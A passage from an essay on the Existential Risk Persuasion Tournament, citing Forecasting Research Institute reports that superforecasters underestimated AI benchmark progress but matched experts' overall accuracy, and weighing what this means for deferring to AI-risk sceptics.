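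Later results from an earlier, larger tournament weaken the argument for deferring to the sceptics. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts on questions that included 38 resolving by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than forecast on tests such as MATH. But across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters' records are therefore a poor reason to trust them about the speed of AI progress. The worried group could still be wrong about alignment, because someone who greatly underestimates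 AI test scores can still be right that developers will keep AI systems under control.
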